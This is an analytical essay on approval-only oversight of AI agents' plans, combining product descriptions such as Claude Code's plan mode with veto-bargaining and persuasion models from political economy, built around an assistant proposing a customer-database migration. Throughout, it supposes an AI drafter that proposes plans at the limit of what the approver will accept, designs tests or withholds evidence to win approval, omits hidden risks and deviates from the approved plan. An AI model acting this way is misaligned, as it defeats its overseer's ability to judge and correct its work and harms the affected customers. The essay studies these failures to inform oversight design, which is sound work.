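# What a Veto over AI-Drafted Plans Guarantees, and Why It Depends on the Approver's Understanding

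## Approving AI-drafted plans, and what refusal is supposed to protect

Under approval-only oversight, a person can accept or reject a plan drafted by an AI system, but does not write or amend the plan or supervise the work that follows. This veto is the person's only check on the plan. It appears to be good protection, since a person who dislikes the plan can reject it and keep things as they are.

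Plan approval has spread with AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last, with tools that let it change files, run commands or operate other software. In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They list reviewing plans before execution among the tools that could help. The agent writes a plan, a person reads it, and work starts only if that person approves. People faced similar choices long before AI, such as when shareholders voted on a merger or patients signed a consent form.

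### Plan approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a setting called plan mode. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* makes the case for it. A task may need dozens of actions, and users who must confirm each one sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. In plan mode, the user instead reviews the whole plan once, "before anything happens", and so judges the overall strategy, which is where Anthropic finds that people most want to exercise judgement.

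The user turns on plan mode with a key combination or a typed command. Claude then reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, while the program blocks edits to the source files until the user approves it. Anthropic documents one exception, for terminal sessions where the user has made available a setting that skips permission checks.

The plan an approver reads is short. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, includes a sample plan for a web page where customers can look up the status of a claim. The plan lists three files to create or change and three steps in order. The only risk listed is that a service behind the page accepts just 50 requests a second, so the page must store answers and reuse them. The proof will be a test that covers four possible states of a claim and a screenshot that matches the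 approved design.

Because no code exists yet, the approver judges a description of the changes, and the plan contains only what the agent selected from everything it read. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a developer's blog post, found that the plan was a plain text file and that Claude Code's built-in instructions told the agent to include only its recommended approach, leave out the alternatives, and keep the file concise enough to scan quickly. Keeping the plan short is sensible for a busy reader, but it leaves the agent to decide which risks to mention.

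The work may also drift from the plan. Anthropic acknowledges that agents often run into things their plans did not cover. Agents settle some of these without asking, and they may hand parts of the job to other copies of the model working in parallel, which makes the work harder to follow. Anthropic advises engineers to update the written plan whenever the implementation departs from it. That keeps the record accurate, but the approver approved the earlier version.

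When the plan is ready, the user normally has three options. "Yes, and use auto mode" starts the work and has a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, check individual actions. "Yes, manually approve edits" starts the work and lets the user review each edit. "No, keep planning" keeps the session in plan mode, and the user tells Claude what to change. Choosing either yes option accepts the plan and also sets how closely a person will watch the work. Shift+Tab ordinarily leaves plan mode, but it approves the plan when the approval prompt is open, so Anthropic tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave without approving.

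Claude Code sessions now usually start in auto mode, whether or not the user asks for a plan. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems a business is running on.

Refusing a plan leaves the source files unchanged, but it cannot undo the effects of commands the agent may have run while planning. These commands are meant for exploration, and most will have no lasting effect. Where auto mode is available, by default the classifier approves most of them without prompting the user.

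According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, the company's coding agent, like Claude Code, drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that can run commands on a company's data and code, but whose plan mode limits it to read-only work until a person has reviewed the plan. European law reflects a similar confidence in the power to refuse. Bengio and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

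Most of these products let users do more than approve or reject a plan. A Claude Code user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, or interrupt the work partway through. Bengio and colleagues report that the major agent platforms have moved beyond simple approval or rejection, citing LangChain, a software maker whose framework lets a person approve, edit or reject each action. The veto is still worth studying alone because rewriting a dangerous step takes the same understanding as spotting it, so a user who sees nothing wrong with the step will leave it in. A manager with no engineering background may, in practice, only be able to approve or reject the plan.

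### The customer records

Suppose a firm pays a large yearly fee for the database system that holds its customer records (names, addresses, orders, unpaid invoices). It asks an AI assistant to find savings. The assistant drafts a plan to export the records, load them into a cheaper system, switch the firm's software over, and close the old account. The move carries a small chance of losing the records for good. The firm's head of operations reads the plan and can approve or reject it.

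The drafter is whoever writes the plan put up for approval, here the assistant. Political economists, who have long studied take-it-or-leave-it proposals, say "setter" or "proposer". The approver is the person or body that can accept or reject the plan, here the head of operations. The customers are neither, although the records are about them, so any guarantee the veto provides is to the head of operations and not to the customers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on AI agents, separates the person or institution that delegates work to an agent from the people the agent affects, who may bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

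The reversion outcome is what happens if the approver rejects the plan. Here the old system keeps running at the old fee, so the reversion outcome is the status quo. But if the old supplier had announced that it would shut the service down in spring, refusal would lead to a hurried move a few months later. A head of operations who compared the plan with the current arrangement would then be comparing it with an option that refusal couldn't preserve.

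"Worse off" can mean several things, so this section uses separate terms for them. The judged value of an outcome is its worth to the approver, given what they believe when deciding. If the head of operations expects the saving and thinks a loss of records is next to impossible, the move has a higher judged value for her than staying put. The informed value is what the outcome would be worth to the approver, by the same values, if they knew the relevant facts and probabilities. An engineer might have told her that exports from this old system often fail partway. She would care about her customers exactly as much as before, but knowing this, she would rather pay the fee.

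Realised value is what the outcome turns out to be worth, luck included. A reckless plan may still deliver the records intact, which makes the approval look wise, and a careful plan may lose them through a fault that nobody had reason to expect. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the approval was sound, particularly when the feared loss is rare, because most firms that take the risk will never suffer it.

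Judged value can differ from informed value because of hidden or misjudged consequences. A hidden consequence is an effect of the plan that the approver does not know of when deciding. For example, the cheaper system may have nowhere to store each customer's consent to receive marketing, so the move would silently drop that information. If the plan does not mention this, the head of operations has no particular reason to ask. A misjudged consequence is an effect that she knows of but whose probability or weight she gets wrong. She may read that records could go missing in the transfer and dismiss the warning as boilerplate. Or she may judge the probability correctly but expect a week of apologetic phone calls, when the firm would in fact face months of invoices that it could no longer prove.

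Whether a consequence is hidden or misjudged depends on what the approver knows and understands. If the drafter leaves out the chance of losing the records, that consequence is hidden from any approver who does not already know of it. If the drafter includes it, the approver may still misjudge it. Fuller disclosure fixes the first problem but may not fix the second. Zhu and Cai make the related point that having an approval interface does not establish that people notice every hazard or understand what they approve. They add that a prompt may be too technical for its reader or may come after the meaningful decision.

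This can happen even when the drafter is honest. The assistant might omit the lost consent data to mislead, to keep the plan short, or because it never checked, and the head of operations sees the same document in each case.

### The claim, and what it leaves open

The argument for approval-only oversight is that someone who can reject a plan never ends up worse off than if she had rejected it. Part of its appeal is that she doesn't have to trust the drafter. Even if the assistant is careless or has aims of its own, a bad plan still needs her approval. She also seems to need little expertise. Designing a database migration takes an expert, but people choose between two options all day, and a shopper can turn down a product she finds too expensive without knowing how it was made. The approver also decides while the plan is still a document, so she loses almost nothing by rejecting it.

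If "worse off" refers to realised value, the claim is false, because a sound gamble can lose. It holds for judged value if the approver follows her own judgement, because she then approves only plans that look at least as good to her as refusing. But the head of operations wants a guarantee about informed value, meaning that the firm will not end up in a position she would consider worse if she had the facts. The veto works only through her judgement, so it secures the reversion outcome against plans she believes are worse, but she will approve a worse plan if she mistakenly believes it is at least as good.

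An approver who does not understand a plan should refuse it. This restores some protection, though it also means turning down good plans that are hard to follow. It also depends on her noticing that she does not understand. The head of operations who takes the risk line for boilerplate feels no doubt, and she cannot be puzzled by consent data she does not know are missing. Refusal also carries risks when the old service is about to close.

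She could ask questions instead. Anthropic advises engineers to ask what a change could break and which step is the riskiest before they accept a plan. Such questions can reveal a hidden consequence, and a firm that moves its records without asking them is being foolish. They also take her beyond approval-only oversight by giving her a second check besides the veto. How useful that check is depends on who answers. If the assistant that drafted the plan answers, it may also miss whatever it overlooked while drafting.

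Even if the approver judges perfectly, "no worse than the status quo" is a weak guarantee, because it compares the proposed plan only with the reversion outcome. Suppose the assistant could instead propose copying the records to the cheaper system, running both systems for a month, checking that they match, and only then closing the old account. That plan would keep most of the saving and remove nearly all of the danger. If the assistant never drafts it, the head of operations can only accept the risky plan or keep paying the old fee, and her veto does not add the better plan to her options.

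*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* reports an instruction to write up only the recommended approach, which presents the approver with a single plan. Claude Code users can choose "No, keep planning" to get another draft, and Anthropic advises asking which options Claude decided against. An approver who can only say yes or no has neither remedy. A drafter could offer her plans that barely improve on the old system year after year, and the veto's guarantee would still hold each time.

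## The proof of the guarantee, and how an error of judgement breaks it

The formal case for the veto comes from research on local referendums. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models a public body, such as a school board or a highway department, that puts a spending proposal to the voters. Nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot, so the voters can only accept or reject this one. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero.

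Voters say yes if they value the proposal at least as much as the reversion outcome. A tie counts as a yes, which Romer and Rosenthal call an arbitrary and unimportant choice. The public body wants the largest budget it can get and knows what every voter wants, so it proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

Everyone who votes yes is therefore at least as well off as if the proposal had failed. People who vote no may end up worse off, however well they understand the question, because a majority can outvote them. A single approver cannot be outvoted, so the one-person version is the best place to test the guarantee.

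Romer and Rosenthal place their voters "in a world of certainty". They explain that this sets aside low turnout and a public body that is unsure what voters want. It also leaves out voters who misunderstand the proposal. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, makes explicit that voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know exactly what the status quo is and what the proposal would do. Romer and Rosenthal named imperfect information as a necessary next step, and Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *Asymmetric information and agenda control*, then studied cases where one side knows more than the other. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process, and that nobody can predict an outcome without specifying who knows what.

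### One drafter and one approver

In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and McCarty (2004) reduce the problem to two players, a legislature that writes a bill and a president who can veto it. Policies lie along a line, and each player prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal point.

For the firm with the customer records, the same line can measure how far the firm economises on its database, from 0 (today's system at today's fee) to 1 (the cheapest system on the market). The head of operations wants a modest saving. Her ideal is 0.3, and her loss from any outcome is the square of its distance from that ideal. The assistant that drafts the plan aims for the largest saving it can find, so its ideal is 1.

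Refusing the plan leaves the firm at 0, which gives her a loss of (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Every plan between 0 and 0.6 gives her that loss or less, so she will accept anything in that range. The drafter picks 0.6, the plan in that range it likes best. Her loss from that plan is also (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, so she is indifferent between approving and refusing, and under the tie rule she approves. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) give the general pattern. When the status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1, an approver whose ideal is below 0.5 gets an offer of twice her ideal.

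The veto still helps her, because without it the drafter would have chosen 1, giving her a loss of 0.49. But the drafter gets the whole gain from moving off the status quo. Sending the plan back would not help her either. Cameron and McCarty report that repeated offers produce the same result as a single offer when both sides know everything, because the drafter knows she will eventually accept 0.6. In their basic model nobody ever uses the veto, since the drafter never proposes anything that would fail. They conclude that the number of vetoes is no guide to how much power the veto gives.

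Now suppose that the head of operations does not know that systems more than a quarter of the way along the line lack features her staff rely on. By her own values, the best policy for her is 0.25. Mistakes like this are common. Austen-Smith, writing on lobbying, points out that decision makers frequently choose policies without complete information about their consequences, such as how a revised Clean Air Act would affect jobs in the car industry.

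The drafter still proposes 0.6 and she still approves. Although she follows the veto rule exactly, her actual loss is (0.6 − 0.25)² = 0.1225, nearly twice the (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 she would have lost by refusing.

Her small mistake hurt her because the plan was already at the limit of what she would accept, which left no margin for error. Any true ideal below 0.3 makes the approved plan worse than refusal, and the harm is 1.2 times the size of the mistake. If her true ideal had been 0.35, the same plan would have left her 0.06 better off than refusing, but only by luck.

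A drafter whose aims are closer to hers would propose a plan she clearly prefers to refusal. If the assistant's ideal were 0.4, it would propose 0.4, and she would expect a cost of 0.01. With the same mistake, the true cost would be 0.0225, still well below the 0.0625 for refusal. A drafter who is unsure of her preferences may also propose something she clearly prefers to refusal. In an example from Ali and colleagues, the proposer does not know whether the approver's ideal is low or high, and when the low ideal is likely enough, it does best with a single offer that either approver would accept. If the two possible ideals were 0.3 and 0.55, that offer would be 0.6, and an approver whose ideal was 0.55 would get almost exactly what she wanted.

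The model describes an extreme. An AI assistant, unlike a bureau trying to maximise its budget, may have no stake in the outcome, and then it has no reason to push each plan to the limit of what a person will tolerate. Sellers come closer to the extreme, because they gain from every price increase that the buyer will accept. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) analyses a seller who advises customers on whether a product suits them. Credulous customers believe the advice, and the seller raises the price until it takes all the benefit they expect. Since they expect too much, they end up worse off than if they had bought nothing.

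Kőszegi's *Behavioral Contract Theory* surveys such contracts, which firms design around customers' false beliefs. Some customers misunderstand the contract itself, for example by overlooking an extra charge. Others understand it but mispredict their own behaviour under it. The head of operations could make this second mistake if she approved the move assuming that her staff would check every transferred record, when in practice they will be too busy.

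### What the proof covers

When the approver's beliefs can be wrong, the approval rule has to use the value she judges each outcome to have. She approves the plan if its judged value is at least that of the reversion outcome. Otherwise she refuses and gets the reversion outcome. In both cases, the judged value of what she gets is at least that of the reversion outcome.

This proof does not use informed value. A conclusion about informed value requires the further premise that whenever the approver judges a plan to be at least as good as refusal, it really is. Lupia calls a failure of this premise an "ex post mistaken inference". A voter makes one when the proposal's expected value is higher than the status quo's but its actual value is lower.

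A veto restrains a drafter only as far as the approver can tell one plan from another. In Lupia's model, voters must decide without seeing what the proposal contains, so its content cannot change anyone's vote and the setter can do no better than propose its own ideal. On the line, the assistant would propose 1 instead of 0.6, and an approver who accepted it on trust would have a loss of 0.49, compared with 0.09 for refusing.

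Lupia also ran laboratory elections under these conditions. When voters could not see the proposal, the option informed voters would have chosen won 22 times out of 40, little better than a coin toss. When they had complete information, it won 37 times out of 40. In further elections, voters could see that the setter had paid a fee to put the proposal on the ballot, and the option informed voters would have chosen won 69 times out of 80. The fee helped because nobody pays it for a trivial change, so voters who were nearly content with the status quo knew to vote no. An AI system can draft a plan at almost no cost, so the approver can't infer from a plan's existence that it makes a large change. She can read the plan, though, so she is somewhere between Lupia's voters who could not see the proposal and the fully informed ones.

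The records case shows how an approver can read a plan carefully and still misjudge it badly. Suppose the move gains the firm 10 (in thousands of dollars) if the records arrive intact and loses it 400 if they do not. Refusal is worth 0. The head of operations has read about the risk and puts it at 1%. The judged value of the plan is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 400 = 9.9 − 4 = +5.9, so she approves. But the true risk is 5%, so the informed value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = 9.5 − 20 = −10.5, and she should have refused.

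This drafter did leave her a margin, the 5.9 that she expected to gain, but she overrated the plan by 16.4, because she underestimated the risk by four percentage points and each point is worth 4.1. The informed gain from approving always equals the judged gain minus the amount by which she overrates the plan relative to refusal, here 5.9 − 16.4 = −10.5. So if an approver's error in that comparison never exceeds some amount, she can never lose more than that amount by approving. This limit is reassuring when the stakes are low, but with a possible loss of 400, the plan turns from good to bad at a risk of about 2.4%, and few readers could reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% one.

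She would be slow to learn her mistake from experience, since a firm that made ten such moves, each with a true risk of 5%, would have a 60% chance of losing nothing.

A hidden consequence can do the same damage even when all the probabilities are correct. Suppose the risk really is 1%, but the move also drops the customers' marketing consents, which will cost the firm 6 to replace, and the plan does not mention this. She values the plan at +5.9, but it is worth −0.1.

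### Misjudging what refusal would bring

An approver who values a plan correctly can still be wrong to approve it if she misjudges the reversion outcome. Suppose that outcome is worth 0, but the head of operations thinks it is worth −8 because she has heard a false rumour that the old supplier is about to raise its fee sharply. The assistant offers a plan that she correctly values at −5. She approves it because −5 is better than −8, and ends up 5 worse off than if she had refused.

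Romer and Rosenthal's central result explains why a drafter might welcome such a rumour. The worse the status quo, the more the voters will accept to escape it, so the more the public body can ask for. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and the voters will approve more spending on the new one if the old one is in worse condition. They also considered school budgets in Oregon, where a district needed its voters' approval to spend beyond a legal base. The base depended on the district's spending in 1916, so in some districts it was close to nothing. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, those districts would spend more than others, because their voters had to choose between the proposal and almost no school budget.

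A fallback that only seems worse has the same effect. If the head of operations wrongly believes that refusal would bring a fee rise, she places the reversion outcome at −0.1 on the line and will accept anything up to 0.7. A drafter who knows what she believes proposes 0.7, which gives her a loss of 0.16, when refusal would have given her a loss of 0.09.

The opposite mistake can help her. If she believes that the old supplier is about to cut its fee, she places the reversion outcome at 0.1 and will accept nothing beyond 0.5. The drafter then has to offer 0.5, which leaves her with a loss of 0.04. Kőszegi points out that overvaluing the alternative can win someone better terms. For any fixed contract, however, a false belief can never leave the person who signs it better off. Her overconfidence about the alternative helps only if the drafter knows of it and changes the plan in response.

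Sometimes only the drafter knows what would happen if the plan were refused. An assistant that has read every message from the old supplier may know whether the service would continue, while the head of operations does not know. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied voters in this position and found that they may learn from the proposal itself, by asking what the setter must know to have proposed this much and no more. Banks (1993), in *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model*, added voters whose preferences the setter does not know, and found that the setter proposes less than it would if the voters knew the status quo.

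A suspicious approver can thus recover some of her protection by reasoning about the drafter, but she needs to know what the drafter wants. Lupia's voters who know the setter's ideal make no mistakes even though they cannot see the proposal, because they can work out what it must be. The head of operations would find this hard with an AI assistant, because she may not know whether it aims for the largest saving, the shortest plan or her approval. Its aims may also determine which facts it lets her learn.

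### Conditions for a guarantee about informed value

The guarantee extends from judged to informed value if the approver values both the plan and the reversion outcome correctly, the execution matches the text she approved, and the process has not changed her values.

She only needs to rank the plan and the reversion outcome correctly, not value each one correctly. If she overrates both by the same amount, the errors cancel and she still chooses well. Errors smaller than the judged gain do no harm either. A rough idea of each is often enough to rank them, as when a plan saves a great deal and has only small, familiar risks. Ranking them correctly becomes hard when they are close in value or when the comparison depends mostly on a rare disaster. The off-switch game, a model from AI theory in which a machine can let a person block its action, also depends on how well that person judges.

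Execution matters because the approver approves a text but is affected by what the agent does. Suppose the plan is to compare two databases and then close the old account. If the comparison tool crashes and the agent closes the account anyway, she may lose the records even though she valued the plan perfectly. She could try to value the approval instead of the text by allowing for the chance that the agent will depart from the plan, but she would need to know how the agent behaves when something goes wrong, and a plan seldom includes this.

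Her values matter because "better off" needs a fixed standard. The head of operations might start the week unwilling to risk her oldest customers' records for any saving. After several long conversations with the assistant about costs, she might sincerely care less about those records. If she then approves the move, it may be an improvement by her new values and a loss by her old ones, and nothing in the proof determines which should count.

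### When undoing a plan can replace foresight

An approver who can undo a plan needs less foresight. Suppose she can see the plan's full effects after it runs and then return to the reversion outcome without loss. She keeps the result if it is better than refusal and reverses it if it is worse, so she ends up no worse off than if she had refused. This guarantee doesn't depend on what she believed when she approved the plan, because she compares the outcomes after seeing its effects.

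Inderst and Ottaviani include this possibility in their model of sales. The customer signs, tries the product, learns exactly what it is worth to him, and can then cancel for a refund. If the refund equals the full price, he cannot lose, whatever the seller told him. They note that lawmakers impose cooling-off periods on doorstep sales, where customers learn a product's value only after buying it.

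The records case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the firm runs both systems side by side for a month, at an extra cost of 1, and that any loss of records shows up in that time. If records are missing, the firm keeps the old system and loses only the 1 it spent on the trial. At the true risk of 5%, this plan is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = +8.5. The head of operations, who mistakenly puts the risk at 1%, would value it at +8.9. The same error that made her overrate the earlier plan by 16.4 makes her overrate this one by only 0.4.

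However, an approver who underrates a risk also undervalues the means of undoing it. If the month of double running cost 5 instead of 1, the head of operations would value the safer plan at 9.9 − 5 = +4.9, less than the +5.9 she expects without double running. She would reject it and approve the plan that is really worth −10.5. Inderst and Ottaviani find the same problem among credulous customers, who underestimate how likely they are to want to cancel. Sellers who target them offer refunds that are too small, and the analysis suggests that they would also make trial periods too short. A legal minimum refund reduces these customers' losses but doesn't eliminate them.

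Reversal also has to be possible in practice. The firm cannot go back to its account with the old supplier once the supplier has deleted it, and it cannot recall customer records that the move exposed to strangers. If an AI agent edits a source file, a programmer can restore yesterday's version in seconds, but nobody can unsend an email that the agent has sent to ten thousand customers.

Reversal fails when harm appears slowly, even if every step could have been undone at the start. The missing marketing consents might be noticed only when a customer complains a year later, and a missing invoice only when someone disputes a debt. By then the month of double running is long over. If the monthly check catches only half of the losses, the plan is worth 8.5 − 0.025 × 400 = −1.5, which is worse than refusing. Approval would make sense only if the check caught nearly three in five losses. The approver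 must therefore predict how quickly a fault would appear, which takes some of the foresight that reversal was supposed to replace.

### Refusing good plans

The head of operations could also overestimate the risk. Suppose the true risk is 1% and she believes it is 5%. She judges the plan to be worth −10.5 and refuses it, when it is really worth +5.9. She forgoes that gain but keeps the reversion outcome. A firm that makes enough mistaken refusals may fall behind its competitors over time, but these refusals cannot break the guarantee, because it uses refusal as its baseline.

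Because of this asymmetry, a cautious approver can demand a margin, approving a plan only if she judges it better than refusal by more than she thinks she could be wrong. On the line, if she required a gain of at least 0.06, the drafter could propose no more than about 0.47. With her true ideal at 0.25, her loss from that plan would be about 0.05, compared with 0.0625 from refusal, so she would still be better off approving it despite her mistake.

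The margin has to be larger than her error, which she does not know. In the records case it would have to exceed 16.4, but no version of that plan can gain more than 10. She would therefore turn down the whole proposal, even in a firm where the risk really was 1%.

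## Approvers who are right on average: persuasion and the selection of plans

The best defence of the veto requires the approver's probabilities to be correct on average across all the plans she might see. She may still misjudge any single plan badly, and she does not need to know how wrong she could be about it, as she would if she relied on a margin.

Her probabilities are correct in this sense if things happen as often as she expects. For example, of the moves she gives a 5% risk of losing the records, one in twenty does lose them. Her probabilities also have to cover the drafter's habits, such as how often it leaves out a problem it has found. If she starts with such probabilities and revises them properly as she reads, her approvals cannot leave her worse off on average than refusing every plan, as measured by informed value.

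The proof takes a few lines. Let V be the informed value of a plan minus the informed value of refusing it, and let m stand for everything she has to go on: the plan, the drafter's arguments, and whatever she infers from its silences. Because her probabilities are correct, the value she puts on the plan after seeing m equals the average of V over all the cases in which she would see m. She approves if that average is at least 0. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Her average gain is therefore

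Σ P(m) × max(E[V | m], 0) ≥ 0,

where P(m) is the probability of seeing m and E[V | m] is the average of V when she does. A drafter can influence which m she sees in which cases, but no term in the sum can fall below 0, so the result holds even for a drafter that wants nothing except her approval.

Single approvals can still end badly. Suppose the plan to move the customer records comes in two versions that look identical to the head of operations: a safe one with a 1% risk, worth +5.9, and a risky one with a 5% risk, worth −10.5. If she knows that three plans in four are safe, the average plan is worth 0.75 × 5.9 − 0.25 × 10.5 = +1.8, so she approves them all. One approval in four is then worse than refusing. A firm that moves its records once in ten years may make too few of these approvals for the gains to offset the losses.

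### When the drafter chooses the test

If only half the plans are safe, the average falls to −2.3 and she refuses them all. To get approval, the drafter could, for example, run a check that passes every safe plan and 56% of the risky ones, and truthfully tell her how the check works and what it found.

Of 100 plans, 50 safe ones and 28 risky ones pass. The safe plans gain her 295 in total and the risky ones lose her 294, so a plan that passes is worth almost nothing on average, and she can reasonably approve it. The drafter now gets 78 approvals instead of none, but more than a third of them are worse for her than refusing. A check that failed every risky plan would have gained her 295 instead of 1.

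Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The persuader can choose which test to run but cannot lie about the result, and the listener draws the correct conclusion from it. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds this to the setter model. The status quo is again 0 and the drafter's ideal is 1. The approver's ideal, θ, depends on facts that neither side knows at first. For the head of operations, these might include how cleanly the old system exports its records. The drafter can commission any study of θ and must report the result.

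The approver's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and θ. Accepting a proposal p instead of refusing therefore gives her an average gain of

E[θ²] − E[(p − θ)²] = p × (2E[θ] − p),

where E[θ] is the ideal she expects, given what she has learned. She accepts a positive proposal if p is at most 2E[θ]. When p is exactly 2E[θ], the bracket is 0 and so is her average gain.

If the approver already expects an ideal of at least 0.5, the drafter proposes 1 and tells her nothing. Below that, it proposes the most she will accept and has to decide only how much to let her learn. Kim and colleagues prove that a risk-averse drafter needs to reveal at most whether θ is above a single cutoff, which is never higher than 0. Two favourable findings of different strength would lead to two different proposals. Merging them gives the drafter the same policy on average without the uncertainty.

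In one of their examples, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between a negative number, here taken as −1, and 1. Without a study, the approver expects θ to be 0 and refuses any increase. The drafter's best study reveals only whether θ is above −1/3. If θ is below −1/3, she correctly refuses. If θ is above −1/3, she expects it to be 1/3, the drafter proposes 2/3, and she accepts. But 2/3 beats the status quo only if θ is above 1/3, so half of her approvals leave her worse off than refusing. Compared with refusing, her results after approval range from 0.89 worse to 0.89 better and average zero.

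The outcome changes a good deal with who learns θ. The table works out the same example under different arrangements.

| Who learns θ | What the drafter offers | Share of cases approved | Approver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing she would accept | None | 0 |
| The approver learns only whether it is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 2 in 3 | 0 |
| Both sides, exactly | Twice her ideal, up to 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.125 |
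| The approver alone, exactly | 2/3 | 1 in 3 | 0.148 |
| The approver alone, exactly | A choice of anything from 0 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.167 |

The drafter proposes 2/3 both to an approver who has seen only its study and to one who privately knows θ. The approver who knows θ accepts half as often and is better off. The last row draws on *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021), in which the drafter can offer a menu. If the drafter does not know what the approver wants and fears a refusal, it may do best to let her pick any point between the status quo and its own ideal, and she then often gets exactly what she wants. An approver gains from what she knows independently of the drafter, but a study the drafter designs can leave her no better off.

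Kim and colleagues' result requires the drafter to commit in advance to a study and to reporting whatever it finds. If the drafter already knew θ and could only make claims about it, the approver would learn nothing, because the drafter would make the same claim whatever θ was. An AI assistant comes closer to the model when it backs its plan with a test that the approver can check, though the assistant has often chosen the test itself. The result also depends on squared losses. If losses grow in proportion to distance, the drafter may need more than two possible findings, and it can do better by seeing the study's finding before it writes the proposal.

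### Learning from a drafter that knows more

A drafter has often studied the problem before the approver sees anything, as when an agent reads a whole project before writing its plan. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) modelled this in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* for the US House of Representatives, where specialised committees write bills and the House sometimes votes on them under a "closed rule" that forbids amendments.

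One of their illustrations is farm policy. The change in farm income is the change in subsidies plus the change in farmers' other income. The committee can pay to learn the change in other income, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The House knows whether the committee has done this but not what it found. The House wants farm income to stay the same, and the committee wants it to rise a little, say by 0.05. Existing policy gives the House what it wants on average, but the actual change in farm income can be up to 0.5 above or below that.

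The House can learn from the bill because it knows what the committee wants. If existing policy would leave farm income more than 0.05 too high or more than 0.15 too low, the committee proposes the change that would leave it exactly 0.05 too high. The House infers the committee's information from the bill and approves it, because rejecting it would be worse. If existing policy would miss by less than 0.05, the House rejects the bill.

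In the remaining cases, existing policy would leave income between 0.05 and 0.15 too low, and the committee always asks for an increase of 0.2. The House can't tell how large the shortfall is within that range, and on average approving is exactly as good as refusing. If income would have been 0.06 too low, for example, the approved bill makes it 0.14 too high. About one approved bill in eighteen leaves the House worse off than refusing would have.

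The House still does very well overall, with an average squared loss of about 0.003, compared with 0.083 if the committee had learned nothing and about 0.016 if the House could amend bills. A committee that expects the House to rewrite its bill has a reason to exaggerate, so the House can infer only roughly what the committee knows. The committee also has less reason to do the research, because the information is worth 0.085 to it under the closed rule but only 0.067 if the House could amend.

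Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that a legislature can gain by giving up its power to amend, as long as the committee's aims are fairly close to its own and acquiring expertise does not take too many resources. This is a serious argument for take-it-or-leave-it approval, but it assumes that the legislature knows the committee's aims. If the committee wanted 0.3 and the legislature thought it wanted 0.05, the legislature would misread the committee's bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel exclude this case by requiring the legislature's beliefs to turn out correct, since they would not expect systematic misperceptions to persist.

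Approvers who cannot infer what a proposal contains from its drafter's aims may look for cues. In one version of Lupia's model, voters cannot see the proposal, but a perfectly reliable endorser tells them which side of the status quo it is on. Voters whose preferred policy is on the other side vote no and are never mistaken. The rest vote for the proposal or the status quo, depending on which looks better on average, and some of them choose wrongly.

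Lupia also ran an exit poll in California in November 1988, when voters faced five rival initiatives on insurance reform. Voters who knew which groups backed which initiative, but could not answer questions about the details, voted much like similar voters who could answer them. The essay *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* disputes the broader claim that such shortcuts let voters control government while knowing little about it.

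Lupia's laboratory elections with a fee may overstate how much a cue helps a lone approver. Lupia counts an election as a success if the setter stays out, which probably happened often, because voters cast only 289 votes in the 80 elections with a fee, compared with 246 in the 40 without one. Individual votes matched the informed choice 73% of the time with the fee, 67% without it, and 95% when voters were fully informed.

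### Wrong starting beliefs

All these models assume that the approver starts with correct probabilities. If the head of operations believes that only a quarter of the 100 plans are risky, when half are, she approves all of them. She expects to gain an average of 1.8 per plan but loses an average of 2.3.

A drafter that knows the true proportion and wants approval now has a reason to withhold information. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), a paper on how people with different starting beliefs respond to the same evidence, analyses this kind of case. If the approver is more optimistic than the drafter, and the drafter benefits from her optimism, it prefers to give her weaker evidence, because it expects honest evidence to bring her closer to its own, less optimistic view. If a better result on each available test points to a better plan, the drafter does best to give her no evidence.

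Differing beliefs can also make persuasion worthwhile. According to 2016 work by Alonso and Câmara that the paper cites, a persuader that could gain nothing from an audience sharing its starting beliefs can usually gain something when beliefs differ and the facts can take at least three forms.

Enough good evidence would eventually correct a mistaken approver. But a single plan gives her little such evidence, and the drafter decides what the plan contains.

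### Consequences the approver has never thought of

The proof adds up only the possibilities that the approver has considered. The head of operations does not know that the customers' marketing consents can be lost, so the proof leaves out that possibility.

If she knew about the problem, she could learn something even from a plan that left it out. Suppose the drafter may withhold facts but never lies. A drafter with good news about the consents would mention it, so she should take silence as a bad sign. Drafters with middling news would then speak up too, until only those with the worst news stayed silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and Kim and colleagues discuss when it would force a drafter to reveal more than it wants to. It can't start if she does not know there is a question about consents, because she then has no reason to find the plan's silence suspicious.

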